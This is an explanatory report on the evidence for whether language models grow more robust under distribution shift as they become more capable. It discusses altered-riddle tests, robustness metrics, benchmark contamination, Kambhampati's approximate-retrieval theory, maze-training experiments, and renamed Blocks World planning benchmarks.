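# Whether AI systems become more robust as they become more capable: the evidence on brittleness under distribution shift

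## What robustness means and how it is measured

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs change in a specified way. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that is small or should not matter. Researchers first measured both at scale in programs that label photographs. Most of the current debate is about language models, the systems behind chatbots.

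Altering a riddle can reveal brittleness. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick to find. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty such pairs for *The Riddle Riddle* and gave them to nine language models, ten times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved an estimated 98.8% of the genuine riddles and 30.1% of the altered ones. The average across the nine models fell from 84.9% to 50.7%, and about nine in ten of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. A hundred adults at Princeton showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

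Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the figures may understate how well they can do when they work through a problem in writing before answering.

Researchers disagree about whether failures like this go away as models become more capable. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model masters a task, it gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Across nine models and six datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) dispute that scale solves the problem, because they found leading commercial models sensitive to typos and formatting in much the same way as smaller ones. But the two groups measured different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counted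 a question as robust if a model's answers agreed across 24 versions of the prompt, whether or not they were right, and they tested no closed commercial models. Romanou and colleagues counted the right answers that a model lost when the prompt changed. Much of the disagreement over robustness similarly involves different definitions of the term.

### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples, with rewards for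 answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Developers never write down a method for solving riddles or adding fractions. The model's methods come from training, and a good test score does not show whether a method is general or only fits problems like those in the training data.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. This text, called intermediate tokens or a "chain of thought", takes extra computation and lets the model split a problem into steps and drop bad guesses. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a single example, a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans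 and a candle against the clues and settled on coffee beans.

### Distribution shift

Let P be the distribution of training examples, that is, how often each pair of an input X and its correct output Y turns up in training. Let Q be the same thing for deployment, when people use the system. For a model f and a loss ℓ that puts a number on each mistake, the expected error under each is:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

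R(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Q

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f, P) and R(f, Q) are error rates. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P, and the resulting increase in the model's expected loss is R(f, Q) − R(f, P).

No method can keep error low for every possible deployment distribution Q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, explains why. If deployment brings a kind of input that never occurs in training, two rules can agree on every training example and give opposite answers on the new inputs. A learner that has only the training data must fail under one of those rules. Any guarantee therefore rests on an assumption about what stays the same. The standard classification, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also follows, sorts shifts by what changes and what doesn't. Under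 covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes. Under concept shift, the rule that connects inputs to answers changes.

The same book has a toy case that fits the riddles. Each input has a core feature, which always determines the answer, and a shortcut feature, which tends to agree with it. If the shortcut agrees almost everywhere in the training data, a learner may rely on it because it is easier to learn, and the mistake won't show up in that data. In the riddles, the shortcut is the form of the question, because a question shaped like a riddle nearly always has a trick answer on the web.

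Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, prove an upper limit on a model's error under distribution shift. With errors scored between 0 and 1, the expected test error is at most the training error, plus twice the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Once it reaches one half, the limit is at least 1, which every model satisfies. The theorem therefore allows for failure under large shifts but doesn't predict it, so experiments are needed to find out whether models fail.

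Developers seldom disclose exactly what they trained on, so experimenters rarely know P. Instead, they can take an established test, change it in one stated respect and compare the scores. Four kinds of change are worth distinguishing.

- Changed surface form: typos, extra spaces, a paraphrase. The question and its answer stay as they were.
- Changed content: the frame is familiar but the facts differ, and often the answer does too, as when the cowboy leaves on Monday. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles in this way.
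- Greater size or new structure: more steps, more objects, or known operations in combinations that training did not include.
- Changed surroundings: other users, later dates, unfamiliar tools, a hospital with a different scanner.

Zhao and colleagues' division into format, task and length covers everything here except surroundings, which are harder to study in a laboratory. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to study them using real requests to a chatbot. They trained small models on requests from some months, user groups or places, then compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on requests from the setting where both would be used. The models trained on requests from other settings lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This does not mean their accuracy fell by 73%, because a model can lose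 a comparison and still answer acceptably.

Any of these changes can happen without anyone intending harm, or an adversary can choose it. Adversarial inputs are ones that somebody searched for because they make a system fail, such as an image with pixels adjusted to fool a particular classifier. Average error under Q is the wrong measure against an adversary, who looks for the inputs on which the system does worst. This report is mainly about natural shift, where nobody is trying to cause the failure.

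A perturbed benchmark is a standard test that researchers have changed in a controlled way. It falls somewhere between natural shift and an adversarial attack, because the changes are deliberate but usually not tuned to one model's mistakes. It is an imperfect stand-in for natural shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

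### Four measures and two models

Three measures compare a model's accuracy on the original test, a, with its accuracy on the shifted test, s. The robustness gap is a − s. The relative drop is (a − s)/a, the share of its original accuracy that the model loses. The error ratio is (1 − s)/(1 − a), the factor by which its error rate grows. If model A falls from 80% to 60% and a more capable model B falls from 95% to 85%, B has a smaller gap (10 points against 20) and a smaller relative drop (about 11% against 25%), but a larger error ratio (3 against 2).

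| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness gap | 20 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 25% | 10.5% | B |
| Error ratio | 2 | 3 | A |

Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the original inputs to 60% on the shifted ones, while model B's falls from 95% to 85%. B's gap is half the size of A's, but its errors triple while A's double. B is still the better choice for the shifted inputs because it gets more of them right. However, a team with only enough staff to catch B's original 5 errors in a hundred would face three times as many as it planned for, compared with twice as many for a team that had planned around A's original score.

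The measures also favor different models. The gap can make weak models look robust, because a model that scores barely above guessing has few points to lose. This may partly explain a result in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), where larger models lost more points than smaller ones when the wording of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed (a correlation of 0.84). The error ratio can make strong models look brittle, because even a small drop multiplies their few errors. A model that slips from 99% to 97% has tripled its errors, while a model at 50% can at most double them.

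Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to take ordinary accuracy out of the comparison. They plot many standard models, with original accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a line through them after converting both accuracies to log-odds. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy β(a) for any original accuracy a, and the effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond the prediction:

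ρ(f) = s − β(a)

Calculating effective robustness for models A and B requires a line that predicts accuracy under the shift from accuracy before it. Suppose the shift reduces other models' odds of a right answer by the same factor as A's, which fall from 4 to 1.5, whatever their initial accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy before the shift should then have about 87.7% after it. B has 85%, so its effective robustness is −2.7 points. If the line instead predicted 82%, B's effective robustness would be +3 points.

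Effective robustness, by definition, excludes gains under shift that come with general accuracy. Each model in a generation could be more accurate under shift than the last, yet all would have zero effective robustness if they stayed on the trend line. The claim that more capable models are more robust can therefore be true of shifted accuracy and false of effective robustness on the same data. The result also depends on which original test is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the first version of the measure relies on a single in-distribution test. That is awkward for language models, whose training data differ from one developer to the next.

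All four measures compare averages, which can stay the same even when individual answers change between right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues examine these changes by asking each question in many equivalent versions. They split the variation in correctness into variation between questions, which reflects difficulty, and variation between versions of the same question, which reflects sensitivity to wording. Because they ran each version only once, the second part also includes ordinary randomness in the model's output, so it is an upper bound on sensitivity to wording.

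### What else can produce a gap

A model may score lower on a second test because contamination inflated its first score, so the gap alone does not establish brittleness. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from questions that reappear as paraphrases or with extra text in front. Developers can filter out exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data based on the questions may remain. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training even on masked or otherwise garbled test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

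New tests soon become contaminated because copies spread quickly through repositories and forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that contamination had worsened sharply within a single month, in both base models (those with only pre-training) and finished ones. One way to look for contamination is to hide part of a test item that can't be worked out from the rest and see how often a model fills it in correctly. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in the hidden part much more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated ones.

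A perturbed benchmark can expose contamination by making the remembered answer wrong. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest; the best performers continued 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The more closely a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. That pattern is hard to explain if the models worked out both answers from the text. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar result for the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does better to switch doors. In a version changed so that staying was right, several models still answered "switch".

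A small gap between the original and perturbed scores, however, does not rule out memorization. In the same study, some stronger models identified the original problem from its disguised version. If the training data contain paraphrases of the test, or the perturbed version itself, both scores rise.

The altered test may also be harder than the original. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) treats a perturbation as a function that acts on either the question or the answer options. One of its perturbations replaces the correct option with "None of these", which leaves the question unchanged but requires ruling out every other option. Similarly, larger numbers in a sum leave the method unchanged but create more chances for error. Romanou and colleagues checked a sample of their altered questions and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information, but a sentence full of typos can keep its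 information and still be harder to read.

The best available control is to test people on both versions. People scored thirty points higher on the altered riddles, so the changes did not make the riddles harder for them. But a model receives text as tokens, and a stray space that a person skips over can change those tokens, so two versions that are equally easy for people may not be equally easy for a model.

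## Kambhampati's account of why skill need not bring robustness

A drop in score on a changed test does not show how a model was getting its answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, thinks language models mostly answer by recombining patterns from their training data rather than by carrying out a general procedure. If he is right, a model can become very good at the problems its training covers and still be brittle just beyond them.

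### How his position changed

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, where each action has preconditions and effects. In Blocks World, a standard exercise, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Kambhampati's group began giving such problems to language models in the summer of 2022. Kambhampati (2024) reported in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that GPT-4 later reached 30% accuracy in Blocks World. Over a wider set of planning problems, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *Position* that about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They concluded that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own.

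Part of Kambhampati's argument is about computing time. Working out whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms can take arbitrarily long, but a language model takes the same time over each token whatever the question. If it answers "yes" or "no" immediately, it can't have worked the answer out. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, which do more computation by writing out more text before they answer.

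Some of the evidence on checking came from graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at recognizing a correct coloring than at producing one. When it criticized its own answers, the results got worse because it rejected correct colorings and ended up with wrong ones. GPT-4's planning also collapsed when the group renamed the blocks and actions, a change that conventional planning programs handle easily. Kambhampati still thought language models were useful for proposing plans that another program could verify.

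*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, solved 97.8% of 600 Blocks World problems, while the best of five older models solved 62.6%. It also solved about half of the renamed problems. Kambhampati and his colleagues called this a clear improvement, but still far from the robustness that real-world applications require. They wrote in their summary that the new systems "do not generalize robustly". When given problems with no solution, the models confidently wrote impossible plans and elaborate justifications for them. The researchers also wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond retrieval.

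By July 2026 Kambhampati no longer disputed that the models work. "We are in wondrous times," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, when asked about an AI proof in geometry. He objected to how others explained such successes. He still attributed them to approximate retrieval, but he now placed it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. In 2024 he had contrasted retrieval with reasoning and found no compelling reason to believe that language models reason at all. His remarks in the essay include no general forecast about robustness, so any conclusion about it has to be drawn from the mechanism he proposes.

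### The proposed mechanism

Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model builds its answer token by token, from probabilities shaped by its training data, so it can produce text that appears nowhere in that data. He traces both the creativity of language models and their fabrications to this process. He illustrates the difficulty of detecting approximate retrieval with the old job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidates to hear it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

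Approximate retrieval is different from contamination. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a model can answer a question by interpolating from similar ones, without having trained on its exact text. Deleting every copy of a test from the training data would therefore not show how a model passes it.

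Post-training adds a verifier, a program that checks answers. Kambhampati and colleagues describe how this worked for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote several attempts at a question, the verifier scored each one by its final answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeated. They call this "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their view, the model becomes more likely to write the kind of text that passed, but does not learn the verifier's rules.

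This training can reward only what a model already produces some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In 16 attempts, a model has about an 81% chance of solving a problem at least once if each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a 1.6% chance if each succeeds 0.1% of the time. The model therefore learns fastest on problems it can sometimes solve and gets almost no signal from those far beyond its ability. As training raises its success rate on the easier problems, it begins to solve slightly harder ones.

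Kambhampati calls the limit of this process the "inference horizon". Quanta Magazine reports that newer models appear to have pushed it outward unevenly, but he doubts that they have learned general methods: "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm." He thinks a 2025 puzzle study by Apple researchers exposed the horizon, though Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the study's results are wrong.

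The remaining piece of the theory concerns intermediate tokens. Kambhampati's group suggests treating them as additions to the prompt that make a right answer more likely:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here T is the task as the user wrote it, PA is the added text (a "prompt augmentation"), LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Kambhampati suggests that such a PA may exist for a given task, and that a reasoning model learns a function, PA = f(T, LLM), that supplies one. The added text doesn't have to be true, relevant or even readable. He compares it to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory.

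The inequality alone is a weak claim, because adding a correct worked solution to the prompt would also raise the chance of a right answer. The disputed claim is that text with no valid bearing on the problem can raise it too. Quanta Magazine describes two studies that partly support this claim. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, which means the remaining 40% to 70% had more than a minimal effect.

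Each premise of Kambhampati's theory implies something about inputs unlike the training data, though he has not set the theory out as a list of predictions.

| Premise | What it implies under distribution shift |
|---|---|
| Models recombine patterns from training data | Accuracy depends on how familiar a problem looks, even when its logic is unchanged |
| Post-training makes text that passed a verifier more likely | Gains are largest on the kinds of problem that the verifier covered, and fade with distance from them |
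| Intermediate tokens are learned additions to the prompt | Invalid text can still help, and the length of the text need not follow the difficulty of the problem |
| The inference horizon moves outward without the model learning the algorithm | Newer models solve larger problems, then fail beyond a new limit |

Skill could grow this way without general robustness. However, the same premises imply that accuracy on any one shifted test should rise once the horizon has moved past it. A new model could outperform its predecessor on every shift researchers have tried and still fail on one they haven't.

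### Mazes and swapped traces

Outsiders cannot check most of this on commercial models, because they don't know what the models trained on. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, including Kambhampati, instead trained small networks from scratch in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Each network had about 380 million weights and learned to find a path through mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

The training text came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The researchers recorded a line whenever A* added a cell to the list or finished with one, and this record is called a trace. Each of the 500,000 training examples consisted of a maze, its trace and a correct path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every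 line a trained network wrote.

The researchers then made a second training set by shuffling the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of an unrelated maze. A network trained on this set learned to write a trace that had no connection to the maze it was given, and then the path.

The experiment used two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops, so only one direct route joins any two cells. The other kind, named after an earlier system, Searchformer, has walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid and can contain loops. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of several kinds, including other loop-free mazes made by depth-first search and cave-like ones made by Drunkard's Walk. A path counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

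| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

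Training on traces greatly improved accuracy, and swapped traces helped about as much as correct ones or more. The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they were more accurate than those trained on correct traces in most of the out-of-distribution tests. They could still lose more accuracy under shift. When the Searchformer-trained networks were tested on Wilson mazes, the one trained on correct traces lost 15.4 points and the one trained on swapped traces lost 43.3. The second was still more accurate only because it had started so far ahead.

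Mixing a small share of swapped traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, but as the share rose further, accuracy recovered until it matched or passed the original level. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than their correctness.

The group also continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths. The accuracy of the Wilson network with swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and from 52.6% to 81.9% on the similar depth-first mazes. It barely improved on mazes of a different kind, rising from 11.7% to 14.4% on Drunkard's Walk mazes and from 0.2% to 0.4% on Searchformer mazes. This is the study's clearest case of skill growing without robustness. The traces did not become more trustworthy either. The Searchformer network with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share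 of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Another network learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. Even a system that follows the right algorithm can be expected to solve fewer long mazes, because longer traces give it more chances to make a mistake. But if the network made mistakes at a constant rate per token, it would have solved roughly 52% and 47% of the mazes in the two longer ranges. It also solved only 72.8% of the mazes with traces under 1,000 tokens, where a constant rate would give around 90%. Kambhampati's theory implies this kind of shortfall on both sides of the training range.

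The simplest test problems had no walls, so any series of moves toward the goal would solve them. A network trained on Wilson mazes solved 5 of 100. On many of the others, it kept generating text until it exceeded its limit of 32,000 tokens. Wilson mazes always have walls to follow, and the network may have come to depend on them.

The swapped traces show that intermediate tokens can help without being valid reasoning about the problem. The networks may still have been reasoning, because a network computes internally with every token it writes and could use those steps to search for a path while writing something irrelevant. The failures on unfamiliar mazes are better evidence that the networks had not learned a general method.

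### From small networks to frontier models

An experiment on a small network can refute a general claim. These experiments show that intermediate tokens can help even when they are invalid, and that a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) can do well on familiar problems without having learned the algorithm. But they don't show how often frontier models fail in the same way.

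The small networks differ from commercial models mainly in their training data. Each was trained on only one kind of maze, so a grid without walls was much further from its training data than it would be from a commercial model's. Networks with the same architecture, differing only in their training mazes, also generalized very differently. Those trained on Searchformer mazes, which have loops and varying numbers of walls, solved at least 19.9% of the mazes of every other kind, while those trained on Wilson mazes failed almost completely on Searchformer mazes.

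Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the comparison on Qwen3 8B, an existing language model with about twenty times as many weights, and found largely consistent results. They caution that its original training data are unknown. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports similar failures in another trained planner, which failed on open maps and on a block whose index number was absent from its training. The second failure is less informative because a network has little chance to learn what a symbol stands for if it has never seen it. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial models.

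### Proofs of open problems

The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Kambhampati's account comes from mathematics. Eighty years ago Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians came to believe that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that this was the first AI proof that would likely have been published in the field's top journal if humans had done it alone.

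The answer to Erdős's problem could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found it. A proof must also be valid at every step, not just plausible. Kambhampati often points out that AI systems owe part of their success to ordinary software that guides and checks them, but that doesn't explain the geometry result. OpenAI says the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no system for searching through proof strategies. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like a human would".

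Kambhampati replies that answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, which gives training a clear signal. In his view, a model can absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to piece together a plausible result, which is then verified, without learning or reliably applying a general reasoning process.

Rare successes are useful when answers can be checked. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand independent attempts. In 10,000 attempts it would have a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and a verifier could pick it out. The same model would be useless to someone who needed a right answer the first time and had no way to check it. A model that proves open problems could therefore still be brittle, but the proofs don't show that it is, and they don't measure how its accuracy changes when a problem is altered.

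The reply does not explain how a model succeeds even one time in a thousand. Nearly all the ways of combining mathematical steps are wrong, and a verifier can only select from what the model proposes. A model that succeeds even occasionally must have learned a good deal about which steps work together in situations that no one had written about.

The content of the geometry proof supports both sides. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, note in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the argument relies crucially on ideas that can, at least in retrospect, be traced to earlier authors. This fits the view that AI recombines existing ideas. But human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, and one of the nine, Arul Shankar, said that the paper shows AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

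According to *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a shorter proof. If so, the intermediate tokens contained real mathematics. Kambhampati's group can accept this, since they claim only that such text need not have an interpretable meaning. Outsiders can't examine the transcript closely because OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead of the original text.

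### What approximate retrieval still rules out

The theory of approximate retrieval is compatible with any single success, because every new proof contains some familiar steps and a defender can always describe it as a recombination. Already in 2024, Kambhampati wrote that extra training on planning problems might improve a model's guesses but would only turn planning into retrieval, so no score could have counted against him. The theory has since become compatible with even more results, because he now places retrieval partway toward reasoning and says only that models "probably" don't learn the algorithm "most of the time".

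The retrieval theory can still rule out some patterns of results. If models retrieve, their accuracy should depend on a problem's familiarity as well as its difficulty. It would count against the theory if a model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem, if its accuracy on longer problems fell only as fast as occasional slips would explain, or if it solved all the easy cases of a problem whose hard cases it could solve. The maze networks showed none of these patterns. Frontier models vary more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the altered riddles, and a theory that treats all language models alike needs to account for that difference.

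Nobody outside the developer can measure how familiar a problem is to a commercial model. A defender of the theory can therefore explain any success by saying that the training must have included something similar, and any failure by saying that the problem must have been too far from what the model had seen. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance which changes should hurt performance, preferably using problems invented after the model's training ended.

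Users may not care whether a model's method counts as reasoning. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever it is called. Mitchell adds that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems even in areas where they can't check the result.

Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt methods from research on babies and animals. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around him. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans failed because he no longer had those cues, even though the sums were no harder. Renaming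 the blocks and actions in a planning problem is a similar test, because it removes the familiar words but leaves the logic intact.

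## Planning problems with the meaning of the words removed

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Blocks World problem as an example. A red block sits on a blue block, a yellow block stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have the blue block on top of the red one. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and has four actions, each available only when its preconditions are true. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

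| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Renamed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x | Attack x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | Succumb x |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty | Overcome x from y |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear | Feast x from y |

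The shortest plan is to unstack the red block from the blue one, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one. The yellow block never moves.

The last column of the table gives the action names in Mystery Blocks World. This is one of the disguised versions that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) included in *PlanBench*, a large set of planning tests. The facts have new names too. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "the hand holds x" becomes "pain x", and "x is on y" becomes "x craves y".

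If the red, blue and yellow blocks are objects a, b and c, the example now starts with these facts: object a craves object b, province a, province c, planet b, planet c, and harmony. The goal is that object b craves object a. The solution has the same four steps as before, now written as feast a from b, succumb a, attack b and overcome b from a.

A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan by applying the stated rules. It uses names only to tell facts and actions apart, so new names make no difference to it. Let γ(s, a) be the situation that action a produces in situation s. Let f swap every name for a new one, never using the same new name twice, and let γ′ be the same rules written with the new names. Then:

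γ′(f(s), f(a)) = f(γ(s, a))

Renaming everything and then taking an action gives the same result as taking the action and then renaming everything. Applying this to each step shows that a plan solves the original problem exactly when the renamed plan solves the renamed problem. The two versions therefore have the same number of solutions of each length, so apart from chance, any drop in a language model's score comes from the change in vocabulary.

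However, the new words can make the problems harder. They no longer hint at what an action does, and they may suggest something false. Long random strings also take up more tokens and are easier to copy wrongly.

### GPT-4 and o1

In an early study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 of them with the ordinary names and 1 with the Mystery names. Including a solved example in the prompt raised the Mystery score to 26, and an example that tracked every step raised it to 54. When random strings replaced the names, GPT-4 solved none without an example and 12 with one.

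Not knowing what the new words meant does not fully explain GPT-4's failure. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that its accuracy reached only 10% when the prompt included a full dictionary translating the Mystery names back to blocks and hands. If GPT-4 had translated the problems and then planned as well as usual, it would have scored about 35%.

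In the same paper, o1-preview solved 317 of the 600 problems when they used the Mystery names and 224 when they used random strings. These are relative drops of 46% and 62% from its near-perfect score with the ordinary names, compared with more than 99% for GPT-4 when given no example. Valmeekam and colleagues created the random strings in case o1-preview had seen the published Mystery names in training. They also changed the prompt format, so the vocabulary may not account for the whole difference between 317 and 224. They wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner", unlike earlier models, which they considered approximate retrievers.

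### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench's standard Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, or types of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocks World, the domains included running an elevator (Miconic), painting floor tiles (Floortile), making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack) and pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban). The largest Blocks World task had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

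Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, a formal planning language, along with worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A validation program, VAL, then checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, including the winners of two of the competition's tracks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

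| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the tasks with ordinary names than any of the planners did, and only three fewer of the renamed tasks than Scorpion Maidu. The two did well on different kinds of task. With ordinary names, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31.

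More capable models did not always lose a smaller share of their successes. GPT-5 solved 44 more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its relative drop was more than twice as large. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a slightly larger relative drop. Accuracy on the renamed tasks rose more steadily with capability. Every model that solved more ordinary tasks also solved more renamed ones, except GPT-4.1, which solved none, like GPT-3.5.

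Small differences in these scores may be due to chance, because each model tried each task only once. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocks World tasks with random strings and 35 with ordinary names, though random strings probably did not make the tasks easier.

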